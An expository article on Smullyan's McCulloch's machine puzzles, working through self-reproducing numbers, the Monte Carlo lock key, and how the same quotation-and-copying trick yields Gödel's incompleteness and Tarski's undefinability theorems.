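# Smullyan's McCulloch's Machine: Number Puzzles about Self-Reproduction and Self-Reference

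## The machine and the number that produces itself

McCulloch's machine is an imaginary device that turns one string of digits into another by two short rules. It comes from Raymond Smullyan's book of logic puzzles, *The Lady or the Tiger?* (1982), in which the reader has to find numbers that the machine returns unchanged or altered in some prescribed way. Solving these puzzles takes no mathematics beyond comparing two strings digit by digit, but the solutions use the same trick Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to build an arithmetical sentence that asserts its own unprovability. With that sentence he showed that no consistent, mechanically checkable set of axioms proves every truth about the whole numbers.

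Smullyan (1919–2017) was an American logician who had also worked as a stage magician. The New York Times obituary, *Raymond Smullyan, Puzzle-Creating Logician, Dies at 97* (2017), described his puzzles as possibly his greatest legacy, but he also studied self-reference professionally. *Languages in which self reference is possible* (1957), published 25 years before the book, is about formal languages in which sentences can refer to themselves.

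The third part of the book begins with a bank in Monte Carlo that has locked the only copy of a safe's combination inside the safe. A wrong combination may jam the lock permanently, so the bank sends for Inspector Craig of Scotland Yard, who makes no progress and goes home to London. There he visits Norman McCulloch, an old friend from Oxford, who has built a number machine but cannot think of a use for it.

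### The two rules

In these puzzles, a *number* is a non-empty string of the digits 1 to 9. McCulloch introduces his numbers as positive integers written without zeros, but their size never matters. It is safest to think of them as strings of symbols, as Bruce Ediger (2013) does in *The Mystery of the Monte Carlo Lock*, a web page with a working emulator of the machine. Writing two numbers side by side joins them end to end and does not multiply them. If X is 23 and Y is 728, then XY is 23728.

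X *produces* Y if the machine, given X, puts out Y. The *associate* of X is X2X: the string X, then the digit 2, then X again. So the associate of 7 is 727 and the associate of 594 is 5942594. The machine follows two rules:

- **Rule 1.** For every number X, 2X produces X.
- **Rule 2.** If X produces Y, then 3X produces Y2Y, the associate of Y.

Given 253, the machine drops the leading 2 and produces 53. Likewise, 27 produces 7. The input 327 begins with a 3, so Rule 2 applies. Because 27 produces 7, the input 327 produces the associate of 7, which is 727. Adding another 3 in front gives 3327, which produces the associate of 727, or 7272727. Adding one more gives 33327, which produces a fifteen-digit number.

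The wording of Rule 2 can confuse readers, and Ediger admits that it confused him at first. To find what 3X produces, one must first know what X produces. In practice, one skips the opening 3s to reach the first 2, takes whatever follows that 2 as plain text, and then works back outwards, forming an associate once for each 3. Digits after the first 2 do not act as commands, even when they look like them. For example, 23327 produces 3327, not 7272727, because the two 3s come after the first 2 and the machine merely copies them.

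The machine therefore accepts only inputs that consist of zero or more 3s, then a 2, then at least one more digit. The strings 2, 32 and 333 produce nothing, and neither does any string that begins with 4. McCulloch's next machine also uses 4 to reverse a string and 5 to repeat one. *McCulloch's second machine*, an entry on Esolang, a wiki of odd programming languages, describes the original machine as the later one with only its first two rules.

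### Finding 323, 33233 and 3273

McCulloch's opening puzzle is to find a number N that produces itself. Craig finds one almost by intuition, which gives others little help in solving it. Izidor Hafner (1987) derives such a number by matching strings, without guesswork, in *McCullochovi stroji*, an article for a Slovene magazine for young mathematicians.

N cannot begin with 2, since the machine would then produce something shorter than N. So N begins with 3 and has the form 3X. If X produces Y, then 3X produces Y2Y by Rule 2, so Y2Y must equal 3X. Y therefore also begins with 3, and we can write it as 3A, where A may be empty. Then 3X = 3A23A, so X = A23A. We now need an A for which A23A produces 3A. The simplest choice, the empty string, works because 23 produces 3 by Rule 1. So X is 23 and N is 323.

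To check it, start from the inside. The string 23 produces 3, so 323 produces the associate of 3, which is 323.

Next McCulloch wants a number that produces its own associate, N2N. Craig solves this one by counting digits. Suppose N is 332X, where X has h digits. The machine takes the associate of X and then the associate of that, and the result is X2X2X2X, with 4h + 3 digits. The puzzle demands 332X2332X, with 2h + 7 digits. The two lengths agree only when h = 2, so X is some pair of digits ab, and the two strings have to match place by place:

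| | |
|---|---|
| What 332ab produces | ab2ab2ab2ab |
| What the puzzle demands | 332ab2332ab |

The first place gives a = 3 and the second gives b = 3. Every other place then agrees, so N = 33233.

Counting digits also rules out any other number of leading 3s, so 33233 is the only solution. With no leading 3 or just one, the output is shorter than the associate of the input. With three, the lengths would agree only if h were 1/3. With four, the output has 16h + 15 digits but the associate has only 2h + 11, and each further 3 increases the excess.

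The third puzzle is to find an N that produces 7N, meaning 7 followed by N itself. If N has the form 32X, the machine produces X2X, which must equal 732X. Both strings end in 2X, so X = 73 and N = 3273. This works because 273 produces 73, so 3273 produces 73273, which is 7 followed by 3273.

### What the 2 and the 3 do

The digit 2 works like a pair of quotation marks. Put it in front of a string X, and the machine returns X without acting on it, whatever digits X contains. So 2X can serve as a name for X, or a quotation of X, because it produces X.

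This reading explains the associate's form. X2X is X followed by 2X, a text followed by its own quotation. The digit 3 is the instruction to build that combination.

Such an instruction is needed because a number cannot reproduce itself by quotation alone. It would have to contain its own complete quotation, but the quotation of N is 2N, which is one digit longer than N. The number 323 avoids this problem by quoting only part of itself. Its first 3 is an instruction, and the 23 after it is a quotation of the digit 3. The instruction makes the machine write the quoted digit twice, first alone and then with a 2 in front. The first copy reproduces the instruction, and the second reproduces the quotation. Programs that print their own source code, known as quines, are divided in the same way into a part that acts and a part that the first part copies.

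So the digit 3 occurs in 323 both as a command, at the front, and as a piece of text, at the back. Only its position relative to the 2 distinguishes the two uses.

The longer solution, 33233, works the same way with one more step. Its quoted text is 33, a copy of the two commands at the front. The inner 3 turns 33 into its associate, 33233, which is the original input. The outer 3 then produces the associate of 33233. Smullyan points out that the pattern continues, with 3332333 producing the associate of the associate of itself and another 3 on each side of the 2 adding another level.

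### McCulloch's law

Nothing in the solution for 7N depended on the 7. The general fact, which Smullyan names McCulloch's law and promises to use again and again, is this:

**For every string A there is a number X that produces AX, namely X = 32A3.**

By Rule 1, 2A3 produces A3. By Rule 2, therefore, 32A3 produces the associate of A3, which is A32A3. Since X is 32A3, this string is A followed by X.

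Taking A = 7 gives 3273. Letting A be the empty string gives 323, which produces itself, since "nothing followed by X" is X. Smullyan states the law only for numbers, so it doesn't cover the empty case, but the two-line proof also works when A has no digits. He also asks for a number that produces 837 followed by itself, and the law gives 328373.

We can also find the formula without guessing. Suppose X has the form 32Z. Then X produces Z2Z, and we need it to produce AX, which is A32Z. Cancelling the shared ending 2Z leaves Z = A3, so X is 32A3. X ends in 3 because the copy of X in the output must begin with the command 3, which can only come from the end of the quoted text.

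The law guarantees at least one suitable X, and sometimes there are others. If A is 332332, the law gives 323323323, but 33233 also works because it produces its own associate, 33233233233, which is 332332 followed by 33233.

For every A, changing the formula slightly to Y = 332A33 gives a number that produces the associate of AY. The inner 3 turns A33 into A332A33, which is AY, and the outer 3 takes the associate of AY. For A = 56, Y is 3325633.

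### Why no other number reproduces itself

A *self-reproducing number* is a number that produces itself. On this machine 323 is the only one, because outputs grow too fast.

Every acceptable input consists of k threes, a 2, and a text of n digits, where k may be zero and n is at least 1, so its length is k + n + 1. Each 3 replaces a string of L digits with its associate, which has 2L + 1 digits. This doubles "length plus one" from L + 1 to 2L + 2. That quantity starts at n + 1 for the bare text and reaches 2^k(n + 1) after k threes, so the output has 2^k(n + 1) − 1 digits.

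| Threes at the front | Length of input | Length of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n + 1 | n |
| 1 | n + 2 | 2n + 1 |
| 2 | n + 3 | 4n + 3 |
| 3 | n + 4 | 8n + 7 |

A number that produces itself must have the same length as its output. Setting k + n + 1 equal to 2^k(n + 1) − 1 and rearranging gives

k + 1 = (2^k − 1)(n + 1).

If k = 0, the equation becomes 1 = 0, which is impossible. If k = 1, it becomes 2 = n + 1, so n = 1. If k is 2 or more, there is no solution. At k = 2 the left side is 3 and the right side is at least 6, because n + 1 is at least 2, and each further 3 in the input adds one to the left side but more than doubles the right. The input must therefore have the form 32a, where a is a single digit. It produces a2a, which equals 32a only if a is 3, so 323 is the only number that produces itself.

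Smullyan has Craig argue case by case. For an input that opens with two threes, Craig compares the output's 4h + 3 digits with the input's h + 3, and he remarks that the gap widens with more threes. A computer search by Håkan Kjellerstrand, in *Smullyan's numerical machines in Picat*, supports his conclusion. Kjellerstrand tested strings of up to ten digits on the machine's enlarged successor. Among those that contain no 4 or 5, his program found that only 323 produces itself and only 33233 produces its own associate.

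The same comparison of lengths shows that no number N produces N2, which is N with a 2 on the end. McCulloch had looked for such a number and could not tell whether none existed or he was just not clever enough to find it. The output must be one digit longer than the input, which is possible only for k = 1 and n = 2, so N would have to be 32ab. But 32ab produces ab2ab, which would have to equal 32ab2, and then the first digits require a to be 3 while the third digits require it to be 2. The same length condition applies to a number that produces 7N, where it leads to the solution 3273.

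So the number does not exist, and McCulloch did not lack the cleverness to find it. His law lets us put any number before the copy of X, because the two strings to be matched share an ending that cancels. Only some numbers can come after the copy. For example, 32323 produces 3232323, which is 32323 followed by 23.

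## Craig's variants and the Monte Carlo lock

When Craig visits again two weeks later, McCulloch has built a larger machine. It keeps the two old rules and adds two more:

- **Rule 3.** If X produces Y, then 4X produces the *reverse* of Y, which is Y written backwards.
- **Rule 4.** If X produces Y, then 5X produces the *repeat* of Y, which is YY.

The reverse of 789 is 987, and its repeat is 789789. As before, the commands in front of the first 2 apply from right to left. In 543245, for example, 245 produces 45. So 3245 produces 45245, 43245 produces the reverse of that, 54254, and 543245 produces the repeat of 54254, which is 5425454254.

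### Self-reproduction by repetition

A machine with the repeat rule can reproduce a number without using associates. Since 252 produces 52, the number 5252 produces the repeat of 52, which is 5252. In 323, the associate supplies the 2 between the two copies of 3. The repeat adds nothing between copies, so the quoted text in 5252 has to include the 2.

This gives a second formula for McCulloch's law. For every A, the number 2A52 produces A52, so 52A52 produces the repeat of A52, which is A52A52. This is A followed by 52A52, as the law requires. For example, if A = 7, then 52752 produces 752752.

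On the new machine, infinitely many numbers besides 323 reproduce themselves. Two 4s in a row cancel, so 344 has the same effect as 3, and Craig concludes that 3442344, 34444234444 and so on all reproduce themselves. He allows any even number of 4s on each side of the 3. Kjellerstrand's program, *Smullyan's numerical machines in Picat*, also found 4342434, which Craig's description doesn't cover. This number reproduces itself because reversing a string, taking the associate and reversing again gives the associate of the original string. In all, the program found eight self-reproducing numbers of up to ten digits, four of which use the repeat rule.

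### Craig's law

McCulloch now asks for numbers that produce their own reverse, their own repeat, the associate of their own repeat, and so on. Craig realises that he can find all of them with one method.

An *operation number* is a string of the digits 3, 4 and 5. For an operation number M, M(X) is the result of applying M's commands to X, starting with the rightmost. So 35(X) is the associate of the repeat of X. The brackets distinguish 3(5), which is the associate of 5, or 525, from 35, which is just two digits side by side. Different operation numbers can have the same effect. Both 45 and 54 give the reverse of the repeat, and 44 leaves every string unchanged.

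If Y produces Z, then MY produces M(Z), so putting M in front of an input applies M to the original output. Craig combines this rule with McCulloch's law.

**For every operation number M there is a number X that produces M(X), namely X = M32M3.**

By McCulloch's law, the number Y = 32M3 produces MY. Putting M in front of Y gives MY, which produces M(MY). So if X is MY, then X produces M(X).

| What X produces | M | X |
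|---|---|---|
| Its own reverse | 4 | 43243 |
| Its own repeat | 5 | 53253 |
| The associate of its own reverse | 34 | 3432343 |
| The reverse of its own repeat | 45 | 4532453 |
| The same, with the commands swapped | 54 | 5432543 |
| The repeat of the reverse of its own associate | 543 | 543325433 |

The top line is correct because 243 produces 43, so 3243 produces 43243, and 43243 produces 34234. In the story, Craig and McCulloch are surprised that they found different seven-digit answers to the puzzle about the reverse of the repeat. Their answers differ because one of them used 45 and the other 54, as the table shows.

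The method still works with a fixed string A in front of X. If Y = 32AM3, then Y produces AMY by McCulloch's law, and MY produces M(AMY). So **X = MY = M32AM3 produces M(AX)**, which is Craig's second law. For example, X = 432943 produces the reverse of 9X, and X = 532753 produces 7X7X, the repeat of 7X.

Reversal also partly solves the earlier problem of putting a string after the copy. Suppose we want X to produce its own reverse followed by 67. That output is the reverse of 76X, so Craig's second law with M = 4 and A = 76 gives X = 4327643, which produces 346723467. The same method works for any other string in place of 67, provided a reversed copy is acceptable.

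### Fergusson's laws

Craig then introduces McCulloch to Malcolm Fergusson, a logician who has found properties of the machines that their inventor missed. Fergusson asks for two numbers X and Y such that X produces the reverse of Y and Y produces the repeat of X. Neither Craig nor McCulloch can find them.

Fergusson works up to his answer from an easier puzzle on the original machine, where he wants two different numbers that produce each other. Craig notices that if X produces 2X, then X and 2X are such a pair, because 2X always produces X. McCulloch's law with A = 2 gives X = 3223. The number 223 produces 23, so 3223 produces 23223, the associate of 23, and 23223 in turn produces 3223.

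In general, one member of the pair can simply quote the other. If Y is N2X, then Y produces N(X) whatever X is, so only X remains to be found. It must produce M(Y), which is M(N2X), and Craig's second law supplies such a number when A is N2:

**For any operation numbers M and N, let X = M32N2M3 and Y = N2X. Then X produces M(Y) and Y produces N(X).**

For Fergusson's opening puzzle, M is 4 and N is 5, so X = 4325243 and Y = 524325243. The number 25243 produces 5243, so 325243 produces Y. Putting 4 in front of 325243 gives X, which therefore produces the reverse of Y. Y is 52 followed by X, so it produces XX.

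Smullyan states several versions of the law. In the version with only fixed strings A and B, X produces AY and Y produces BX when X = 32A2B3 and Y = 2BX. For example, if A = 7 and B = 8, then X = 327283 and Y = 28327283. In the version that also has operations M and N, X produces M(AY) and Y produces N(BX) when X = M32AN2BM3 and Y = N2BX.

Adding quotations extends the construction to chains of any length. Suppose we want X to produce M(Y), Y to produce N(Z), and Z to produce P(X). Let Z be P2X and let Y be N2Z. Then X has to produce M(N2P2X), so we can take X = M32N2P2M3. If the three operations are reverse, repeat and associate, X is 432523243. Smullyan connects the pairs with the double recursion theorem, a result about computable functions.

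These formulas do not give every pair. Esolang lists 43243 and 34234, which produce each other because each of them produces its own reverse.

### Which rules the laws need

In the chapter "Let's Generalize!" Smullyan sends Craig to Norway on a case and takes over the mathematics himself. He wants to know how much of the machine these laws really use, and he answers with three theorems:

- McCulloch's law holds on any machine that has Rule 1 and Rule 4, as well as on any machine that has Rule 1 and Rule 2.
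- Any machine that obeys McCulloch's law obeys both of Craig's laws.
- Any machine that obeys Craig's second law and Rule 1 obeys Fergusson's laws.

The formula 52A52 proves the statement about Rule 4. The argument above for Craig's laws needed a Y that produces MY, or one that produces AMY, regardless of how the machine gets one. Likewise, the argument for Fergusson's laws used Craig's second law only to get X, and Rule 1 only to make N2X produce N(X).

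So every solution that uses a 3 to copy has a counterpart that uses a 5. M52M52 can replace M32M3, and M52AM52 can replace M32AM3. 452452 produces its own reverse, as 43243 does, but is one digit longer.

### The lock's conditions

The lock in Monte Carlo works with letters instead of digits. A *combination* is any string of capital letters, and it either opens the lock, jams it, or is *neutral*, meaning that it has no effect. All Craig has to go on are some notes by a man named Farkus. They describe some combinations as "specially related" to others without ever defining the phrase, but they give five conditions. Condition Q holds for every combination x, and the other four hold whenever x is specially related to y:

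- **Q.** QxQ is specially related to x.
- **L.** Lx is specially related to Qy.
- **V.** Vx is specially related to y written backwards.
- **R.** Rx is specially related to yy.
- **Sp.** y is neutral if x jams the lock, and y jams the lock if x is neutral.

None of the conditions is about a combination that opens the lock. But Sp doesn't require x and y to be different, so a combination could be specially related to itself. Such a combination would be neutral if it jammed the lock, and would jam the lock if it were neutral. No combination can both jam the lock and be neutral, so this one must open it.

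Craig saw this before he left for London, but he cannot find a combination that is specially related to itself until McCulloch and Fergusson show him a third machine. On this machine, 2X2 produces X. If X produces Y, then 6X produces 2Y, 4X produces the reverse of Y, and 5X produces YY. Replacing 2, 6, 4 and 5 with Q, L, V and R, and "produces" with "is specially related to", gives Farkus's first four conditions. A number that produces itself on this machine therefore translates into a combination that opens the lock.

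### Deriving the key

Finding such a number is harder than before because a quotation now needs a mark at both ends. There is no associate operation to put a Q between copies, and L can add a Q only at the front.

Suppose a string of commands S turned every y into yQyQ. Since QyQ is specially related to y, SQyQ would be specially related to yQyQ. Choosing S as y would make SQSQ specially related to itself, so SQSQ would open the lock.

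S has to turn y into yQyQ. V reverses y, L puts a Q in front, V reverses the result to give yQ, and R repeats that to give yQyQ. The command that acts first stands closest to the quotation, so S is RVLV and the key is **RVLVQRVLVQ**.

Each line below adds one command to the line above it:

| Combination | Specially related to | On the digit machine | Condition used |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRVLVQ | RVLV | 254642 produces 5464 | Q |
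| VQRVLVQ | VLVR | 4254642 produces 4645 | V |
| LVQRVLVQ | QVLVR | 64254642 produces 24645 | L |
| VLVQRVLVQ | RVLVQ | 464254642 produces 54642 | V |
| RVLVQRVLVQ | RVLVQRVLVQ | 5464254642 produces 5464254642 | R |

The key has the same design as 5252. A string of commands acts on a quoted copy of itself, and repetition makes two copies of the result. The only difference is that the key must also attach the closing Q. McCulloch's law also holds on this machine, since for every A, the number 54642A54642 produces A followed by that whole number.

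Several programs run these machines. Ediger also emulates the lock but leaves out Sp, so the page shows what a combination is specially related to, but not whether it opens the lock. The page also has a version in the notation of Marnix Klooster, who published his own derivation of a key. Finding a suitable input for a desired property is a search problem, and Hafner compares the puzzles' rules to a program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states conditions and the computer searches for something that meets them. microkanrenpy's *Monte Carlo Lock puzzle* takes this approach in Python, with the rules and Craig's laws written as relations between strings.

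### Other keys and the shortest one

Esolang's *McCulloch's third machine* gives two more numbers that produce themselves. One is 4564245642, or VRLVQVRLVQ, which has the same four commands in a different order. The other is one letter longer: 46452464522, or VLVRQVLVRQQ, where the commands copy the quoted text and then attach the last Q.

A combination that is specially related to itself has the form PQtQ, where P is a string of commands and t is the quoted text. P must contain an R. Without one, the result is shorter than the combination itself, because each L adds only as much length as it takes up and the two Qs around t disappear.

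Suppose P has exactly one R, v V's, a L's to the right of the R and b L's to its left, and that t has n letters. The L's on the right act before the doubling and those on the left act after it, so the result has 2(n + a) + b letters. The combination has n + v + a + b + 3. Setting these equal gives n = v − a + 3, so the key has **6 + 2v + b** letters. With two V's, the key has ten letters if there is no L to the left of the R and eleven if there is one.

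Could a key of this kind have fewer than ten? Checking the cases shows that it could not:

- **One R and no V.** Any L would leave a Q at the front of the result, but the combination begins with a command. So P is just R, t has three letters, and tt must equal RQtQ. This forces t to be RQR, and then the two sides are RQRRQR and RQRQRQ.
- **One R, one V and no L after the R.** The length is eight, and the result is a four-letter string written twice, ending in Q. P then has two or three letters. If it has two, t begins and ends with Q, so the result begins with Q too. If it has three, t is the same as P, which can only be VRL, RVL or RLV. The results begin LRV, LVR and QVL, so none of them matches.
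- **One R, one V and one L after the R.** The length is nine. The V must act last to move the new Q away from the front, so P begins VLR and the result is a four-letter string written twice, then Q. The fifth letter must therefore be V, which leaves no room for another L in P. The only candidate is VLRQVLRQQ, and it gives QRLVQRLVQ.
- **Two or more R's.** The result has at least 4n letters, so t has at most two. The commands add no letter except Q, so t must contain every other letter in the combination, including R. If P has an L, then t is made of R and L and P has no V, which leaves a Q at the front. If P has no L, the Qs must come from t. Then P is all R's, and the result is longer than the combination.

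The shortest combinations that are specially related to themselves therefore have ten letters. Smullyan writes that the shortest key he knows has ten letters, but his conditions imply that an eight-letter combination also opens the lock.

Esolang points out that 52546422 produces 5464254642. In letters, RQRVLVQQ is specially related to RVLVQRVLVQ. By Sp, RVLVQRVLVQ would be neutral if RQRVLVQQ jammed the lock, and would jam the lock if RQRVLVQQ were neutral. But RVLVQRVLVQ opens the lock, so RQRVLVQQ opens it too, even though it is not specially related to itself.

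Smullyan gave an 18-letter solution to a similar puzzle, about a string of letters that names itself, and challenged readers to shorten it. In *A brief digression*, Lippert (2012) reports solutions of 12 and nine letters, and nine is the minimum. The lock may also have a key with fewer than eight letters, because the argument that RQRVLVQQ opens it applies equally to a combination that leads to a self-related one after several steps.

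## From numbers that produce themselves to sentences about themselves

A number that produces itself makes no claim, so it is neither true nor false. In the fourth part of the book, Smullyan turns numbers into sentences. He imagines a mathematical system in which every number labels a sentence. Some of the sentences are true, some are provable, and every provable one is true. Two conditions connect the system to McCulloch's original machine:

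- If X produces Y, then sentence 8X is true exactly when sentence Y is provable.
- Sentence 9X is true exactly when sentence X is not true.

So 8 means "provable" and 9 means "not". To get a sentence that means "this sentence is not provable", we need an X that produces 98X. By McCulloch's law, 32983 is such an X, since it produces 9832983. By the first condition, 832983 is true exactly when 9832983 is provable. By the second, 9832983 is true exactly when 832983 is not true. Therefore 9832983 is true exactly when it is not provable. If it were false, it would be provable, which is impossible in a system that proves only true sentences. So 9832983 is true but not provable in the system.

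The machine builds the whole sentence from the 32983 inside it, and the 98 in front adds the claim that the result is not provable. The machine that solved the lock would also work, and on that machine the sentence is 98546429854642.

### Fergusson's logic machine

The book approaches this result through a machine that Fergusson built to prove facts about positive whole numbers, which here are ordinary quantities, not strings. The machine works with a numbered list of sets, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and every statement has the form "x belongs to Aᵧ". The code of that statement, written x\*y, is x ones followed by y zeros, so "3 belongs to A₂" has the code 11100. The machine proves a statement by printing its code, and it never prints the code of a false statement. Fergusson wants to know whether it can prove every true statement.

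Three facts about the list decide the matter:

- The set numbered 8 contains exactly the numbers that the machine can print.
- The set numbered 3n contains exactly the numbers that are not in Aₙ.
- The set numbered 3n + 1 contains exactly the numbers x for which x\*x is in Aₙ.

The third fact matters most because x\*x is the code of "x belongs to Aₓ". Applying it to 8 gives 3 × 8 + 1 = 25, so A₂₅ contains every x for which the machine can prove "x belongs to Aₓ". Tripling 25 gives 75, so A₇₅ contains every x for which the machine cannot prove it. The statement "75 belongs to A₇₅" is therefore true exactly when the machine cannot prove it, so it is true and the machine cannot prove it.

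Taking the two steps in the other order turns 8 into 24 and then 73, which gives a second such statement. Tripling a set's number twice brings back the same set, so 675 also works, as do infinitely many others. Fergusson builds more machines, but each time he or his friends find a truth that the new machine cannot prove.

Smullyan then replaces the particular numbers with general conditions. Suppose a system can name the set of codes of its provable sentences. Suppose also that whenever it can name a set A, it can name the set of numbers outside A and the set of numbers x for which x\*x is in A. If such a system proves only truths, some true sentence is unprovable in it. This is the book's general form of Gödel's theorem. Smullyan says, without proving it, that the systems in Gödel's 1931 paper meet the conditions.

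A sentence can also assert that it is refutable, meaning that the system can prove its negation. If the system proves only truths, this sentence must be false, because if it were true, the system could prove its negation, which would be false. Since the sentence is false, it is not refutable, and it is not provable either.

### The machine that prints sentences about its own printing

Smullyan's textbook *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* opens with the best-known version of the argument. A blog post, *gödel's incompleteness illustrated* (2017), calls it the simplest demonstration of undecidability its author has seen. In *A Simple Example of Definitions of Truth, Validity, Consistency, and Completeness*, the physicist Paul Benioff uses the same machine as the starting point for a quantum version.

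The machine prints strings of the five symbols ~, P, N, ( and ), and whatever it can print it prints eventually. The *norm* of a string X is X(X), so the norm of P~ is P~(P~). Strings of four forms count as sentences:

| Sentence | True exactly when |
|---|---|
| P(X) | the machine can print X |
| ~P(X) | the machine cannot print X |
| PN(X) | the machine can print X(X) |
| ~PN(X) | the machine cannot print X(X) |

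Suppose that the machine never prints a false sentence. Then **~PN(~PN) is true, and the machine never prints it.**

By the last line of the table, ~PN(~PN) is true exactly when the machine cannot print the norm of ~PN, which is ~PN(~PN) itself. If the machine printed this sentence, it would have printed a falsehood. So the machine never prints it, and the sentence is therefore true. The opposite sentence, PN(~PN), is false, so the machine never prints that one either.

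Benioff finds the sentences that refer to themselves by counting symbols. If X has n symbols, then ~PN(X) has n + 5 and X(X) has 2n + 2. These are equal only when n = 3, which leads to ~PN(~PN). The same count for PN(X) gives n = 2 and the sentence PN(PN), which asserts that the machine can print it. This sentence is true if the machine prints it and false if the machine does not, and the rules do not determine which is the case. Löb's theorem settles the corresponding question for provability in arithmetic.

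*The Lady or the Tiger?* has the same machine in a different notation. There N means "not", A means "the associate of", and a dash replaces the brackets, so the true sentence that the machine can't print is NPA–NPA. Replacing N, P, A and the dash with 9, 8, 3 and 2 gives 9832983.

Fergusson's laws carry over too. Let Y be NPA–P–NPA and let X be P–Y. Then X means that the machine can print Y, and Y means that it cannot print X. If the machine printed X, then X would be true, so the machine could print Y. Y would then also be true, so the machine could not print X, which is a contradiction. So the machine cannot print X, and Y is true. If the machine cannot print Y, then Y is a true sentence that it cannot print; if it can, then X is such a sentence, but the rules do not determine which case holds.

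Smullyan also replaces the machine with a logician who believes only true sentences, and "printable" with "believed". The logician reasons perfectly and knows how to read the sentences, but he can't use our proof to reach the sentence that means he does not believe it, because the proof assumes that all his beliefs are true. If he knew that, he would believe the sentence and thereby make it false. He therefore cannot know that all his beliefs are true. Smullyan relates this to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

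### The norm in 1957

The norm is older than McCulloch's machine. In his 1957 paper on self-reference, Smullyan defines the norm of an expression as the expression followed by its own quotation. The associate has the same form.

The paper uses the norm to build what it calls Tarski sentences, after the logician Alfred Tarski. A Tarski sentence for a set W is true exactly when it belongs to W. In English, one would be:

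W contains the norm of "W contains the norm of".

The norm of the quoted phrase is the phrase followed by its quotation, which is the whole sentence. If W is the set of expressions that a system cannot prove, the sentence is Gödel's sentence.

The classical method instead uses diagonalisation, which replaces the variable x in an expression with a quotation of the whole expression. The sentence then becomes: W contains the diagonalisation of "W contains the diagonalisation of x". Formalising this requires a description of substitution, which means finding every x and replacing it. The norm requires only joining two strings end to end, which Smullyan calls far easier to formalise.

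### Three short proofs

In "Truth and Provability" (2013), Smullyan simplified the setup further, for readers who know no symbolic logic. Kurahashi and Tominaga give exact definitions in *Smullyan's truth and provability* (2024). Certain strings are *predicates*, and each predicate names a set of strings. A *sentence* HX is a predicate H followed by a string X. It is true if X is in the set that H names, and false otherwise. No predicate may be the beginning of a longer predicate, so a sentence splits into its two parts in only one way.

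Two symbols build new predicates from old ones:

- nH names the set of all strings that H does not name.
- rH names the set of all predicates K for which KK is in the set that H names.

The letter r stands for "repeat". A fixed point of H is a sentence S that is true exactly when HS is true.

**Every predicate H has a fixed point, rHrH.** The sentence rHrH is true exactly when the string rH is in the set that rH names. By the rule for r, rH is in that set exactly when rHrH is in the set that H names, which is the condition for HrHrH to be true.

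**No predicate names the set of true sentences.** For any predicate H, let S be a fixed point of nH. Then S is true exactly when nHS is true, which is exactly when S is not in the set that H names. So either S is false and in that set, or S is true and not in it.

**If H names only true sentences, there is a sentence S such that H's set contains neither S nor nS.** The same S works. If S were in H's set, it would be true, and then it would not be in H's set. So S is not in the set, which makes it true. That makes nS false, so nS is not in the set either.

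The second result is Tarski's theorem for this small language and the third is Gödel's, with H read as "provable".

The fixed point rHrH plays the same role as 32A3, with H in place of A. In each, a copying command acts on a text that contains another copying command. The repeating version, 52A52, is an even closer match. But 32A3 produces the exact number A32A3, whereas rHrH and HrHrH are different strings that are either both true or both false, which is enough for self-reference in logic.

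| Unprovable truth | "Not" | "Provable" or "printable" | Copying | Quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9832983 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| NPA–NPA | N | P | A | dash |
| ~PN(~PN) | ~ | P | N | brackets |
| rnHrnH | n | H | r | no mark needed |

The argument about truth also explains the chapter called "The Machine That Never Got Built". An inventor named Walton wants a machine that takes two positive whole numbers x and y and puts out a number M(x, y). Writing x# for M(x, x), he asks for three properties:

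1. For every a there is a b such that M(x, b) and M(x#, a) are both odd or both even, whatever x is.
2. For every b there is an a such that one of M(x, a) and M(x, b) is odd and the other even, whatever x is.
3. There is an h such that M(x, h) and x are both odd or both even, whatever x is.

Walton has built machines with any two of these properties, but the one with all three only buzzes. Craig writes to him that the properties contradict each other. The second and third together give an a for which M(x, a) is odd exactly when x is even. The first property gives a b for this a. Setting x = b, b# and M(b#, a) are both odd or both even, which the choice of a rules out. If odd and even stand for true and false, the first property corresponds to r, the second to n, and the third to a predicate that names truth.

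### Which results depend on which

Kurahashi and Tominaga also ask how the three theorems depend on one another when a language lacks n or r. In any such language, truth has no name exactly when every predicate that names only true sentences leaves out at least one. This follows almost immediately, because a predicate that named all the true sentences and no others would name truth. Smullyan liked this route to Gödel's theorem. In an interview with Simply Charly, he points out that arithmetic can define provability in an axiom system but not truth in arithmetic, so the two must differ and some truth is unprovable.

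Fixed points are equivalent to a fact about falsehood. If H had no fixed point, HS would be true exactly when S was false, so H would pick out the false sentences. Every predicate therefore has a fixed point exactly when no predicate separates the false sentences from the true ones. (For this result the paper leaves aside sentences that consist of a predicate followed by nothing.)

To get Tarski's theorem that truth is unnameable, a language needs negation as well as fixed points. Kurahashi and Tominaga give a language that has fixed points but can name truth. It has only r and one basic predicate, which names the empty set. Putting r in front gives predicates that also name the empty set, so no sentence is true. Every predicate H has a fixed point, since any sentence S is false and so is HS. The basic predicate names the set of true sentences, because that set is empty too.

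The theorem about truth, as stated above, does not rule out a predicate whose set contains every true sentence, no false ones, and some strings that are not sentences. The stronger version shows that no such predicate exists. Kurahashi and Tominaga apply it to a language built from arithmetic, in which every formula with one variable becomes a predicate, n is negation, and r applies a formula to its own code number. This yields Tarski's original theorem, that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true arithmetical sentences. The corresponding version of the third result shows that a set of axioms is incomplete if it is definable in arithmetic and proves only truths.

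### How much of Gödel's proof the puzzles contain

The mathematician James Henle, in Scientific American's *The Entertainer*, admires puzzles like these but doubts that they do much to explain Gödel's work. His example is a language with the letters N, P and R, for "not", "provable" and "repeat", in which NPRNPR asserts its own unprovability. "In no sense is this Gödel's theorem," he writes. "But it's great fun." *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) argues more broadly that readers need to follow the proof at a fairly technical level, because informal accounts leave them unclear about what the theorem covers.

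Henle is right that a large part of Gödel's proof is missing. Smullyan provides quotation and copying by rule, stipulating that the digit 2 quotes and that r repeats. Arithmetic has addition and multiplication but no such rules, so Gödel had to show how to use formulas about numbers to describe strings of symbols, copy them, and check proofs.

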